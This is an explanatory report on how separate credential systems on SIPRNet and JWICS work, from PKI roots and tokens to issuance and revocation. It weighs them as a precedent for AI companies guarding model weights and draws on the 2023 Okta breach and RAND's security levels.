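# Separate credential systems on classified US government networks as a precedent for AI companies

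## Classified networks, credentials and the case for copying them

The United States government stores and transmits classified information on networks separate from the public internet and from the unclassified systems that many of the same people use for routine work. These networks also have separate login credentials. A Defense Department employee who works on both kinds of system carries two smart cards, and the card for the unclassified network does not work on the classified one.

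Here, credential separation means that the protected network has its own credential issuers and accepts no account, key or token that is valid on the ordinary network. It is relevant to companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, because they hold files that a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to copy and because they usually check identity in a very different way.

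### Three networks

NIPRNet is the Defense Department's unclassified internal network. It carries routine business such as email, forms and internal websites, and gives its users a protected route to the public internet. Military personnel, civilian employees and contractors all use it.

SIPRNet is the department's network for information up to Secret, the middle of the three US classification levels. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) maintains the communications links beneath these networks. Its Secret-level data service provided email, web services and file transfer for official business, along with a gateway to federal agencies, intelligence agencies and allies that share information at the same level, according to *Secret IP*, a DISA page archived in 2016.

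JWICS carries Top Secret information and compartmented information, which is open only to people an agency has approved for a particular subject. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs it for the military and the intelligence agencies. It began in the 1990s as a video link between DIA headquarters and the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk, a government technology trade outlet. Users now treat it as "the daily system", according to an official quoted by the Department of Defense. The number of users is uncertain. MeriTalk puts it at hundreds of thousands, while DIA's chief information officer, Doug Cossa, told a conference that more than a million people depend on the network, as Breaking Defense reported.

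People on SIPRNet and JWICS write email and share files all day under separate credentials. A company that studies these networks can learn from a working office system, with its everyday friction, rather than from a vault that a few custodians rarely open.

### One login on SIPRNet

To log in at a SIPRNet workstation, a supply officer puts her token, a smart card that holds her private keys, into the reader and types a PIN. The PIN only unlocks the card, so a thief would need both. The network's login server then has to establish who she is.

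A private key is a secret number with a public counterpart. Software can use the public key to check signatures made with the private key, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. At each login, the officer's workstation sends the token a new piece of data. The token signs it and returns the signature, and the private key never leaves the token. The server then checks the signature against the officer's public key. A match shows that someone has the right token and has unlocked it, but not yet whose token it is, because a public key is only a number.

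The name comes from the certificate, a signed statement that binds a public key to a named person, role or device. A certificate authority (CA) is the system that signs certificates once staff have checked the applicant's identity. The root is the top CA, whose key every relying system trusts directly. The server checks that the certificate leads back, signature by signature, to a root it trusts, that it has not expired, and that the issuer has not revoked it (permanently cancelled it before its expiry date). For its unclassified certificates, the Defense Department runs an online service that reports whether a certificate is good, revoked or unknown, according to the department's public DoD Cyber Exchange site. If every check passes, the server opens the account for the name on the certificate.

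Public key infrastructure (PKI) consists of the authorities, staff, hardware and rules that issue, check and cancel certificates. An unclassified login follows the same steps with a different card, the Common Access Card (CAC). *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Increment 2*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), lists the same uses for both cards: reaching restricted websites, enrolling in online services, and encrypting, decrypting and signing email.

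The two credentials differ in their root. DoD Cyber Exchange explains that the CAC's certificates come from authorities under the Defense Department's own root, while the SIPRNet token's come from authorities under the root of the National Security Systems PKI, which serves Secret networks across the federal government. (Top Secret networks have another, the Intelligence Community PKI.) If the officer put her CAC into the SIPRNet reader by mistake, the login would fail even with the correct PIN and a mathematically sound signature, because the server would find no path from her certificate to a root it trusts.

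### One identity provider for email, code and compute

Companies commonly hand this job to an identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft's Entra ID, which checks a user's login and confirms the user's identity to other systems. Under single sign-on, an engineer who opens the code repository is sent to the provider's login page, where she enters a password and a second factor, such as a security key. Her browser then returns to the repository with a short signed statement of who she is. The repository checks the provider's signature and lets her in. The browser also keeps a session token (unrelated to the smart cards above), a string of data that stands in for the login until it expires. When she later opens her email or requests time on a computing cluster, the provider confirms her identity again without a new login.

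With single sign-on, a company can enforce one strong login rule everywhere and shut out a departing employee in one place. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization's report on protecting frontier models from theft, includes single sign-on among the measures for the lowest of its five security levels.

Little public information exists about how AI companies separate their credential systems. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reported that OpenAI built the identity layer of its research supercomputers on Entra ID. OpenAI's job advertisement for an *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* described a single team whose access systems protect "model weights, customer data, and critical systems". Neither fact settles whether the same directory controls researchers' access to both model weights and email, since one team can run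 several directories. Common practice in the industry makes a shared directory plausible but doesn't establish that OpenAI uses one.

Where a company does share one provider, a breach of it can give an attacker access to the model weights. An attacker who steals a session token skips the password and the second factor. With administrator rights at the provider, the attacker can reset an engineer's login or add a new account to a group that may use the weights. With the provider's signing key, the attacker can forge statements about any user. In each case the systems that hold the weights treat the attacker as an authorized user, so a firewall that admits authorized users does little to help. The hijacked account still needs the right permissions, the company may admit only devices it knows, and frontier models take up terabytes, which RAND expects to make copying easier to monitor or prevent.

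### The Okta breach of October 2023

From September 28 to October 17, 2023, an attacker had access to the system in which Okta's customers filed support requests. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023), by Okta's chief security officer, reports that an employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in the browser of a work laptop, and that the username and password of a service account (an account for software, not for a person) had ended up in that Google account. Bradbury thought the attacker had most likely compromised the employee's Google account or personal device.

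The service account could view and update support cases. Some cases had HAR files attached, which are recordings of browser traffic that help support staff reproduce a fault, and some of these files contained session tokens. The attacker accessed files belonging to 134 customers, less than 1% of Okta's total, and used the session tokens to take over the Okta sessions of five of them.

Okta's customers noticed the breach first. 1Password, which makes a password manager, reported suspicious activity on September 29, but Okta's staff initially suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. BeyondTrust, a security company, made a report on October 2, and a third customer did so on October 12. Okta's investigators missed the downloads for 14 days because they had searched the logs for access to support cases. The attacker had gone straight to the system's list of files, which leaves a different kind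 of log entry. On October 13, BeyondTrust supplied an internet address that led the investigators to the service account.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was the fifth target. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues reported in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that the attackers had used an authentication token from Okta to get into Cloudflare's Okta instance, and that the security team had contained them before they touched customer systems. But Cloudflare failed to replace one access token and three service account credentials that had also leaked. The company disclosed in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that an attacker, which it believed to be a nation state, had used these four credentials to reach an internal server and read some documentation and a limited amount of source code. Cloudflare cut off the access on November 24.

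Okta revised its findings once, adding in *October Customer Support Security Incident* (2023) that the attacker had downloaded a report of customer names and email addresses. It closed the case after Stroz Friedberg, an outside forensics firm, found no evidence of further malicious activity.

The Okta case is good evidence that a breach at an identity provider can spread to its customers. By Bradbury's account, the intruder was in a support tool, but that was enough to get into customers' identity systems, and some of Cloudflare's source code was also stolen. The case is weaker evidence that an intruder could go from a provider to a model's weights. None of the three victims Okta named develops frontier models, so that last step is an inference from how single sign-on works.

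Smart cards alone would have prevented the first theft in this case, because a browser cannot save a private key that stays on a card. The session tokens could still have been stolen, because a system issues them after the login, however strong the login was. Stolen sessions from the ordinary provider do not work on the protected systems because those systems do not accept that provider's sessions.

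### Weights and security levels

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By its 2024 figures, a thief who had copied the weights could run a model for well under a cent per thousand words, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The thief would also need the model's architecture, which RAND thought was harder to keep secret than the weights. A weight enclave is the isolated set of systems where a company stores and uses the weights unencrypted.

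RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of attacking model weights, four of which work by compromising existing credentials. It then defined five security levels by the attackers a system can likely stop. SL1 covers amateurs, SL2 covers most professional attackers who act opportunistically and with moderate effort, and SL3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. A system at SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading state groups, meaning those they can carry out more than 100 times a year. SL5 adds the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND describes the measures for each level as a starting point for security teams, not a compliance standard.

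### The argument from precedent

The case for copying the classified networks rests on four premises:

1. Classified networks face the same state attackers as AI companies.
2. Classified networks keep credentials separate.
3. The separation is part of what protects them.
4. The parts that do the protecting need no government powers.

If all four premises hold, a company can put separate credentials on its weight enclave and expect some of the same protection. Premise 2 may be true of some layers of a network and false of others. Premise 3 is harder to establish, because the classified networks also have encryption, guarded buildings and cleared staff, and these could be what keeps them safe. Premise 4 could fail if the smart cards work only because the state can investigate and prosecute the people who carry them. The argument also leaves out price. The following sections test premises 2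 to 4 and examine the cost.

Premise 1 holds loosely. Cloudflare's case supports it most directly, since the company, a private technology firm, believed that a state had used stolen credentials against it. RAND listed severe breaches at several US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft to argue that heavy spending on security does not guarantee safety. The list is weaker evidence of shared attackers, because the Microsoft breach was the work of Lapsus$, a hacking group rather than a state. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* reported OpenAI's statement that malicious cyber actors already target AI models, but this does not point to states in particular. The public record probably understates the danger, because many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never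 become public. However, even the most advanced states mount such operations infrequently, and outsiders cannot tell whether states value model weights as highly as war plans. The systems also differ in exposure, since a commercial model has to answer requests from the internet, while SIPRNet has no public customers. For a company that aims at SL4 or SL5, which RAND defined by the operations of state-level attackers, the two cases are similar enough to be worth comparing.

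## What is separate on SIPRNet and JWICS, layer by layer

SIPRNet has its own certificate authorities, tokens, accounts and card readers. But the same agencies run the certificate authorities for SIPRNet and the unclassified side, each person has the same ID number on both, and SIPRNet uses a secure version of the same personnel database. Premise 2 of the argument from precedent, that classified networks keep credentials separate, therefore holds for the keys and cards used to log in, but only partly for the organizations and records behind them. Official documents show that JWICS has a separate PKI but disclose little more.

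### The network

The *Instruction for National Security Systems Public Key Infrastructure X.509 Certificate Policy* contains the basic rules for credentials at the Secret level. It comes from the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security policy for classified government systems. Version 1.3.3 dates from October 2014.

SIPRNet has its own endpoints, but Secret traffic can cross the same cables as unclassified traffic. The committee allows "edge devices", which connect to both a Secret network and an unclassified one, to carry Secret data over an unprotected network inside two encrypted tunnels. The keys for the outer tunnel are cryptographically separate from all others on the network. An edge device's certificate lasts 14 months, while an ordinary device's can last three years. Credential separation therefore doesn't include separate cabling, though the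 two networks meet at every edge device.

### Three PKIs

The government has three PKIs, one for each kind of network:

| Networks | PKI | Who manages it | The Defense Department's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | Federal PKI | Federal PKI Policy Authority | Common Access Card (CAC) |
| Secret | National Security Systems (NSS) PKI | Committee on National Security Systems, with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) as final authority | SIPRNet token |
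| Top Secret | Intelligence Community PKI | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Not disclosed in the committee's instruction |

The committee set up the NSS PKI to close the gap between the other two. Its Policy No. 25 requires federal agencies to get certificates for their Secret-level systems from the NSS PKI. Agencies that already ran their own PKIs on classified networks had until October 1, 2012, to place a certificate authority under the common root. An agency can run its own authority under that root or use a shared one. DISA manages the shared service, which began issuing tokens in June 2013, according to DoD Cyber Exchange.

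The Department of Defense sets the rules for its own part in *Public Key Infrastructure and Public Key Enabling* (2023). The root behind the CAC is separate from the Federal PKI but has a formal trust link with it.

SIPRNet has its own systems for issuing credentials, but the same organizations run them and their unclassified counterparts. The NSA operates the root authorities for both unclassified and Secret certificates, though the two roots have different keys. DISA operates issuing authorities for both, and one program office supervises the two PKIs. The committee requires that the hardware and software of an NSS certificate authority do no other work, which keeps the machines separate even where one agency runs both sets.

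### How a server tells one certificate from another

The Committee on National Security Systems restricts ordinary NSS certificates to protecting information at Secret or below, on Secret networks. They may not be used on JWICS, or on NIPRNet, even though NIPRNet's information is less sensitive.

Every certificate below the root contains a certificate policy identifier, a registered number for the set of rules under which it was issued. The identifier for a person's NSS certificate on a hardware token is 2.16.840.1.101.3.2.1.21.2. If the private key is stored in software, the last digit is 1. Five more identifiers cover devices and partner organizations. A server can check the identifier against a list of those it accepts, so a server that accepts only hardware tokens can reject a software certificate even though both kinds have valid signatures and lead to the same root.

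The committee leaves this check to whoever runs the server. Issuers do not have to mark the field as critical, which would make software reject a certificate if it could not process the field, and the committee warns that systems that ignore the identifiers do so at their own risk. A CAC fails before this check because its certificates do not lead to the NSS root, so the identifiers only distinguish among certificates that do. The committee grants no waivers from its rules. A practice that departs from them must fit an existing identifier, be put off until the policy changes, or get a new identifier that lets other systems recognize and refuse it.

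### Cross-certification

Allied governments have their own PKIs, and their staff sometimes need to reach US Secret systems. Under cross-certification, the NSS root signs a certificate for the ally's certificate authority. A SIPRNet server can then trace an allied officer's certificate through that authority to the NSS root, which the server already trusts. No US office has to issue the officer a token, but the officer still needs permission to use the system.

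Only the director of the NSA can approve such a link. A governing body of member agencies first compares the partner's rules with the committee's, and the two sides sign a memorandum recording any discrepancies. A partner that does not meet every rule can receive only "peer" identifiers, so a server that reads identifiers can distinguish the partner's certificates from American ones. The committee judges these peers by whether they can protect Secret data on Secret networks or set up protected links to US Secret networks.

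System owners in the Defense Department can also trust an approved partner directly by installing the partner's certificate chain on their servers. For SIPRNet, DoD Cyber Exchange lists two groups of approved outsiders: federal agencies under the NSS root, and partner PKIs that the department has specifically approved, such as those of countries in the Combined Communications-Electronics Board, a military communications body of the United States and close allies. NIPRNet accepts a wider range, including some commercial PKIs and certificates that approved vendors issue to contractors. The department bars those contractor certificates from classified networks.

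Some joint operations run on purpose-built networks that use a U.S. Coalition PKI, whose root the Air Force operates. Nobody can use that PKI's certificates to log on to NIPRNet or SIPRNet. The department also has a certificate policy for an "S-Interoperability Domain", presumably a bridge for partners at the Secret level.

A link to an allied Secret network is compatible with credential separation because the allied credentials are not valid on the ordinary US network, but a link to the PKI behind the CAC would not be. If the director of the NSA signed a cross-certificate for that PKI, a SIPRNet server could trace a path from a CAC to a root it trusts, and only the identifier check and the account rules could still stop the login. The committee's test for peers weighs strongly against signing one, but the roots stay separate only as long as officials keep refusing to do so. A company with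 two certificate authorities would depend on its own administrators in the same way.

### Tokens and readers

Most public detail about the card comes from the Air Force's *SIPRNet Hardware Token Frequently Asked Questions* (2011). The Air Force wrote it just before the general rollout, so some of the equipment may have changed since.

The SIPRNet token is a card with no photograph, printed name, bar code or biometric data, and it does not open gates or doors as a CAC can. Its chip has a different design from the CAC's and runs at a different voltage. It holds three certificates, one for identity, one for signing email and one for encrypting it. The NSA classifies the token as Secret while it is unlocked and in use, and as an unclassified item of high value once it is out of the reader, so users can carry it without a safe.

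The Air Force approved one model of card reader for SIPRNet workstations and one software program for using the token. It did not approve the software that runs the CAC or authorize the use of readers from NIPRNet workstations on SIPRNet. A single card for both networks was already a goal in 2011, but industry could not yet supply one with adequate separation at an affordable price. The department's 2023 instruction still provides for two cards.

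A CAC in a SIPRNet reader normally fails before any certificate reaches the login server. A correctly configured workstation reads only SIPRNet tokens, so it detects the CAC as unauthorized and blocks the PIN. On a badly configured workstation, the Air Force treats the insertion itself as a potential security violation, and investigators check whether the card picked up classified data or brought in malicious code. A user who mistakenly puts a SIPRNet token into a NIPRNet workstation must not type the PIN. If she does, she must return the token to a registration office, which revokes its certificates, and the local security officer investigates.

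Other login devices can supplement the token on SIPRNet but can't replace it for ordinary users. Under the Department of Defense's *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) for Unclassified & Secret DoD Networks* (2025), certificates are the primary means of login on both the unclassified and Secret networks. A SIPRNet user may also use a YubiKey, an RSA SecurID token or certain SafeNet tokens to reach particular systems, but only after logging on to the Secret network with an approved certificate. The department does not approve Okta's or Microsoft's login app for any classified network, although it accepts particular versions of both for sensitive unclassified information. It also bars personal devices from classified networks. YubiKeys, RSA tokens and SafeNet tokens are acceptable on the unclassified side too, so separation does not require a different manufacturer for every device.

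### Accounts and personnel data

A SIPRNet token is useless without a SIPRNet account. The Committee on National Security Systems requires every person applying for a certificate to have an account on a Secret network before a registration office issues one. The Air Force asked for an active email address ending in smil.mil, SIPRNet's domain. The accounts are in SIPRNet's Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing network users.

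The login name is not separate. For card login, administrators build it from the person's Defense Department ID number, which also identifies them on unclassified systems, and add the smil.mil domain. Registration staff take the applicant's details from a secure version of the department's personnel enrollment database. DISA's Global Directory Service, which publishes revocation lists, is also available on both networks. None of these shared items is secret in the way a private key is, so sharing them does not let anyone log in, but an error in a person's record could affect both sides.

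The Department of Defense gives administrators a separate token for their privileged SIPRNet accounts. This token contains only an authentication certificate. One administrator may therefore have a CAC, an everyday SIPRNet token and an administrator's token. A thief who took the everyday token and its PIN could read the administrator's email but could not use the privileged account.

### Issuing staff

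At most bases, according to the Air Force, a local registration authority (LRA) issues SIPRNet tokens from a dedicated workstation. The LRA is a registration office that works under a central one. The personnel offices that hand out CACs do not issue SIPRNet tokens. At smaller sites, a trusted agent checks the applicant's identity and passes the request on, but cannot approve a certificate. People who lose a token report it to the registration staff. Machines that reset CAC PINs cannot reset SIPRNet tokens.

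The registration staff for the unclassified and Secret PKIs still belong to the same parent organizations. Each military service and defense agency appoints staff for both, and DISA audits the registration authorities of both.

### What official documents disclose about JWICS

The Committee on National Security Systems identifies the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as the manager of the Intelligence Community PKI but does not describe how the PKI works. The Department of Defense's 2023 instruction excludes systems that handle compartmented information under the authority of the Director of National Intelligence, including JWICS. The instruction does direct the head of the department's PKI program to coordinate with the intelligence community's PKI manager so that the department's systems can support joint and allied operations. The department's 2025 memorandum on login methods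 covers only unclassified and Secret networks.

These documents show that Top Secret networks have their own PKI under different management from the other two. They do not show who operates its root, what card or device a JWICS user carries, whether every login needs a second factor, or how JWICS accounts relate to accounts on other networks. The department's published credential rules do not cover anything above Secret. JWICS may use tokens much like SIPRNet's, or practice may differ between intelligence agencies. An argument from precedent that depends on cards, readers or login rules therefore has to be based on SIPRNet.

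### Four tests of the separation

#### A stolen CAC and its PIN

A thief with a stolen NIPRNet card can log in to that network as the card's owner until the Defense Department revokes the owner's certificates. The thief should not be able to log in to SIPRNet with it, because both the workstation and the server there should reject the card.

The CAC could still help the thief indirectly. It is the usual pass to military sites, and the Department of Defense gives it as an example of the credential that admits people to rooms with closed networks, so it might get the thief closer to a classified workstation. The CAC is also the Defense Department's version of the federal PIV card, and the Committee on National Security Systems accepts a valid PIV card as the only identity document an applicant for an NSS certificate needs to show. But the thief would have to appear in person, pass for the woman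 in the photograph, and ask for a token in the name of someone who already had a clearance and a SIPRNet account.

#### A compromised unclassified directory

An attacker with administrator rights over a NIPRNet directory can reset passwords, create accounts and add them to privileged groups. None of this changes an account on SIPRNet, where the login also needs a signature from an NSS token. The attacker learns who works where and, because the two networks use the same ID numbers, can work out SIPRNet login names. This helps with choosing targets but doesn't give access to SIPRNet.

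This result assumes that administrators have not set the SIPRNet directory to trust accounts from the unclassified directory. The certificate rules do not cover that setting, so a company that copied only SIPRNet's certificates and tokens could still let accounts from its ordinary network into its restricted one.

#### A compromised unclassified certificate authority

An attacker who has the signing key of an authority that issues CAC certificates can produce valid certificates in anyone's name. SIPRNet servers would reject these certificates, even if the attacker had the key of the unclassified root.

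Enrollment is the weak point. When a person presents a PIV card to prove their identity, staff must check it electronically if the issuer offers such a service, and the issuer's own records could confirm a forged card. The checks of the person's clearance and existing SIPRNet account would still apply, because they do not depend on the card's certificate. The committee also lets some people who request certificates for edge devices prove their identity with a PIV certificate on an unclassified network. Before these people can accept the new certificate, the registration office must confirm that they hold an NSS certificate and its private key.

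A separate root gives no protection against an insider or intruder who can reach both sets of machines. The NSA and DISA run authorities on both sides, and the 2023 instruction assigns the work to agencies, not named teams, so it does not show whether the same people have access to both.

The outcome would be worse if the compromised authority belonged to an ally whose PKI the NSA had cross-certified, because the forged certificates would then chain to a root that SIPRNet servers trust. The remaining defenses would be the policy identifiers, the need for an account with the right permissions, and quick revocation of the cross-certificate. For a compromised authority within the NSS PKI, the committee requires the issuer to publish the revocation within 18 hours of notification.

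#### The same PIN or password on both sides

A reused PIN is of little use to an attacker. The SIPRNet PIN has 8 to 16 digits and is stored only on the token's chip, and five wrong entries in a row lock the token. Someone who recorded the PIN at a NIPRNet keyboard would still have to steal the token and get to a SIPRNet workstation. The committee does not explicitly forbid users to reuse their CAC PIN on the SIPRNet token. However, it requires the PIN to be protected at the same level as the data it gives access to, and the Air Force treated the SIPRNet PIN as classified in 2011. A user who types the same PIN into an unclassified machine arguably breaks both rules.

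A reused password is more dangerous, because on some systems it may be the whole credential. SIPRNet users logged in with a username and password before the tokens arrived, and turning on card login for an account did not turn off its password. In 2025 the Department of Defense ruled that officials may no longer authorize login with a password alone, except in specific cases. One exception is an emergency administrator account, with a password that is kept in a locked container, retrieved only under two-person control and changed after each use.

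Where administrators enforce the rule, a password stolen on NIPRNet does not open the user's SIPRNet account. If an older SIPRNet system still accepts a password alone, an attacker who has the user's password and can reach the system gets the user's access, despite the separate root, token and issuing staff.

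## How a person gets, keeps and loses a SIPRNet token

A separate card protects SIPRNet only if registration staff give it to the right people and cancel it when they should. The Committee on National Security Systems sets the minimum rules for issuing and cancelling cards, and each military service adds its own procedures. The Department of the Air Force's *Identity, Credential and Access Management (ICAM)* (2021) still directs registration staff to follow the committee's instruction.

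Suppose an Air Force captain moves to a job that needs SIPRNet access. She already has a CAC, an unclassified account and a Secret clearance.

### The account request

The captain needs a SIPRNet account before registration staff can issue her a token, so she starts by filling in and digitally signing an access request, DD Form 2875. A government sponsor signs to confirm that her work requires the access, and a security manager signs after checking her clearance and background investigation. The form then goes to the staff who create accounts. She must also sign a user agreement and complete a security awareness course, which she has to repeat every year or lose her access.

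A first-time user has no SIPRNet token yet, so the captain presumably signs this form with her CAC. The sponsor and the security manager may sign with their CACs too.

The Department of the Air Force requires SIPRNet users to submit a new access form whenever moving to a new post or base changes the access they need, whereas people with ordinary unclassified accounts can keep their old form when they change jobs.

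### The four checks

The captain next visits the LRA, the registration office at her base. Before anyone issues a certificate in her name, an RA officer or trusted agent must check four things:

1. **Identity.** She appears in person with a valid PIV card, such as her CAC. Otherwise she brings two original documents from the list that US employers use to check a new hire's right to work, and at least one must be a valid state or federal photo ID.
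2. **Citizenship.** The officer finds it in an authoritative source, such as a security database, or the captain shows a passport, a birth certificate or a government ID that denotes citizenship.
3. **Clearance.** An authoritative source must show at least a current Secret clearance.
4. **Account.** She must have an account on an accredited US Secret system or network.

The officer or agent then signs a declaration that they verified all this. The committee requires registration staff to keep the identity records for at least ten and a half years, so investigators can find out who approved a doubtful certificate and on what evidence.

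If the captain has not accepted her certificates within 30 days of the identity check, the office has to confirm her identity again.

Once she holds a valid identity certificate, she can use it to prove all four points when she applies for a signature or encryption certificate. The new certificate must carry the same name and expire by the date of her next in-person check. This saves her a visit, but any mistake the officer made in the first check carries over into the later certificates.

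### Keys, PIN and signed acknowledgement

In the usual visit, as the Air Force described it in 2011, the LRA verifies the applicant face to face and takes her details from Secure DEERS, the secure version of the Defense Department's personnel enrollment database. The LRA then gives her a token and a one-time password, and she goes to a kiosk to complete enrollment and choose her PIN.

These steps run on software called the Token Management System, which the NSA manages and DISA hosts at sites in Pennsylvania and Oklahoma. According to DOT&E, it formats tokens, registers users, enrolls tokens, resets PINs, stores and recovers copies of encryption keys, and suspends, restores and revokes tokens. The system's authoritative source of personnel data is Secure DEERS.

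The token itself or another NSA-approved hardware device must generate the captain's private keys. If another device generates them, it may not keep a copy after loading them onto the token, except for an authorized copy of the encryption key. The captain cannot back up or copy the keys herself.

The identity, signing and encryption certificates on the token each last up to three years. Once they expire, the holder may no longer use the identity and signing keys but may still use the encryption key to read old messages.

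The committee wants random PINs where possible and prohibits sequences, repeated digits, dates and other easily guessed PINs. In 2011 the Air Force required users to change their PIN only if someone else might have learned it.

Finally, the captain signs a form accepting responsibility for the certificate and its key. The issuer needs her signature before it lets her make effective use of the key.

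At small sites, a trusted agent does the identity check. Under the Air Force's 2011 procedure, an LRA elsewhere shipped the token to this agent and sent the same agent the first PIN by encrypted email. The agent passed both on to the user, who had to change the PIN. The process could take ten business days or more.

This remote procedure had a weakness, because the trusted agent held both the private key and the PIN for someone else's certificate for a time. The committee's 2014 instruction forbids any single trusted agent from having both. It also bars staff from activating a token until its owner has acknowledged receipt. By 2021 trusted agents were providing tokens from a Token Management System workstation on registration instructions from the LRA. That may have fixed this weakness, though the Air Force's manual does not describe how the PIN reaches the user.

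### Looking after the token

The captain must keep the token in sight while she uses it and on her person when she doesn't. If it leaves her control even briefly, she has to return it to the LRA. Anyone who finds a SIPRNet token must turn it in to the LRA rather than give it back to its owner, since nobody can tell what happened to it while it was missing.

When the captain transfers to another base, she closes her SIPRNet account and hands in the token. The LRA wipes it and puts it back into stock. It can be reissued because nothing on its face identifies her. At the new base, she goes through the issuing process again. Generals and senior civilian executives keep their tokens when they move. For them, the LRA at the old base changes the site code in the Token Management System and notifies the new base in a digitally signed email.

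### Renewal and the six-year limit

Suppose the officer checked the captain's identity on June 1, 2021, and she received her certificates that day. They expire by June 1, 2024. Before then, she can request new ones electronically and sign the request with her current identity or signing certificate. The second set can last until June 1, 2027, because the committee allows no more than six years between an in-person identity check and the expiry of an identity certificate based on it. To get a third set, she must appear in person again. If she lets her certificates expire before requesting new ones, she cannot use them to sign the request and has to repeat the initial checks.

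The new set of certificates normally comes with new keys. The committee uses "renewal" to mean issuing a new certificate for the same key, but a key's lifetime is also three years, so replacing a certificate that has run its full term requires a new key.

An electronic request proves that the sender has the token and knows the PIN. The committee also requires that the last in-person check is recent enough, that the name and other details are still correct, and that nobody has revoked the certificate. It does not require staff to look up the clearance or the account again. The captain could therefore use SIPRNet tokens for up to six years on one set of checks, and meanwhile the issuer depends on someone to report any change.

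If a token holder's clearance or account lapses, the issuer must revoke the certificate. The Department of the Air Force orders staff to suspend access to classified systems immediately when someone's clearance is suspended, denied or revoked. Commanders then review whether to revoke the hardware token as well. In the meantime, the suspension keeps the person off those systems, though the certificate on the token may still be valid.

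When a wave of three-year certificates expired in 2016, users had to renew them through a registration authority, a process DOT&E called time-consuming.

### Locked, mislaid and stolen tokens

If the captain knows her PIN, she can change it at her own workstation. If she forgets it or locks the token, she has to go to an RA officer, an LRA or a trusted agent. Trusted agents are not supposed to approve certificates, but in a 2016 test, the Token Management System let them renew one by accident when they meant only to reset a PIN.

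If a token holder has left her token somewhere she thinks is safe, she or her superior officer can ask an issuer that offers suspension to put the certificates on hold. A superior might also request this if a token holder fails to turn up for duty. The RA officer reviews each suspension at least monthly and revokes the certificate if the agreed period runs out and nobody asks for an extension.

To lift the suspension of a token holder's identity certificate, her superior has to decide that the circumstances warrant it and tell the registration staff through an authenticated channel. She cannot use the suspended key to prove who she is, because a thief who had the token and PIN could do the same.

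The token is revoked if it is stolen or confirmed lost. If someone later recovers it, the committee requires staff to destroy it. The captain needs a memorandum from her commander before the LRA can issue a new one.

A token holder can sign the revocation request with the same key she is reporting stolen. This carries little risk, because a thief who sent such a request would only cancel the token he had stolen.

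### How quickly a revocation takes effect

An issuer revokes a certificate by adding its serial number to a certificate revocation list, a signed list of cancelled certificates that servers download. The revocation takes effect on each server only after the issuer has published the updated list and the server has downloaded it.

When a token is stolen, the issuer must publish a new revocation list within six hours of staff first opening a valid request. A central repository collects each agency's list within six hours of publication, and agencies that rely on the certificates must fetch the lists from the repository at least every six hours. In the worst case, another agency's local copy therefore won't show the revocation until about 18 hours after staff open the request.

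Servers may take longer to reject a stolen token. The committee lets each server's operator decide how often to download a new list, and an issuer can mark a list as good for up to seven days. A server that kept using its copy until it expired could accept a stolen token for most of a week. Some issuers may offer an online status service, which can shorten the delay, but the committee does not require one.

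A thief who does not know the PIN gains little from the delay, since the token locks after five wrong guesses. The delay matters more when the person losing access is the token's owner, who knows the PIN. If the captain were dismissed and nobody suspected that her key was compromised, the issuer could wait for its next routine list, which comes out at least once every 24 hours. If staff validate the request in the last two hours before that list comes out, it can wait for the following one. Her commander would do better to close her account at once and collect the token.

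When a user hands in a token, the issuer must revoke its certificates unless nobody suspects a compromise, the key cannot leave the token, and staff have guarded the token, wiped or destroyed it, and recorded all this.

Even a mandatory revocation can fail. In 2016 a registration authority's report showed about 500 certificates still active after staff had terminated the tokens that held them. The Token Management System should have revoked them automatically. DOT&E did not report that anyone had misused them. An active certificate is harmless if the token that held its key has been wiped, but dangerous if the token was lost. From April to June 2016, the Token Management System also had performance problems that slowed issuing and revocation for every service and agency, until new hardware reduced them.

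### Why the issuer keeps a copy of only one key

When the captain enrolls, the issuer places a copy of her encryption key in a protected store, a practice called key escrow, before it issues the certificate. The committee requires escrow for encryption keys and forbids it for identity and signing keys.

The reason is that if the captain's token broke and no copy of the encryption key existed, nobody could read the encrypted email she had received. If she lost her signing key, she could get a new one, and other people could still check her old signatures with the old public key. But someone else with a copy of the signing key could sign as her, and she could then plausibly deny any signature. Someone with a copy of her identity key could log in as her.

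This division works only if no key does both jobs. The committee therefore prohibits a personal certificate from covering both signing and encryption.

The captain can recover her old encryption keys, and registration staff can load them onto her new token so she can still read her archive. Testers tested this function on the Token Management System in 2016. Keys from a hardware token may go only onto another hardware token.

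Other people can also request the captain's encryption key, including her superiors, law enforcement or counterintelligence agents, and agents of the federal courts. Two people in trusted roles, at least one of them an RA officer, must carry out the recovery. The committee does not require anyone to tell her about it, although the issuer must have told her at enrollment that it would hold a copy of her key.

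The escrow store is a valuable target. An intruder who copied and decrypted it could read encrypted messages he had also collected. He could not log in as any user, because the store contains no identity keys. The issuer keeps each key in the store for at least a year after its certificate expires and then archives it.

### Certificates for roles and machines

Some certificates name a job or a machine. A watch desk at an operations center may need one account that passes from shift to shift, and a web server needs a certificate so that users' computers can recognize it. Because a job or a machine can't present identity documents at a registration office, the committee requires a named person, the PKI sponsor, to be responsible for each private key.

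For a role certificate, the registration staff verify that the role exists and check the sponsor's identity and authority to request the certificate. The sponsor must verify everyone who uses the key, either by confirming that they hold a valid NSS certificate and its key or by putting them through the same four checks. The sponsor also keeps a list of who has access and removes people who leave the role. In the Air Force, a senior officer or commander appoints the sponsor. Only one person at a time may use a role account there, and a log is kept of who used it.

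If a sponsor leaves without appointing a successor, the Department of the Air Force requires staff to mark the certificate as compromised and revoke it. This can interrupt work, but it prevents a shared key from staying in use after everyone responsible for it has left.

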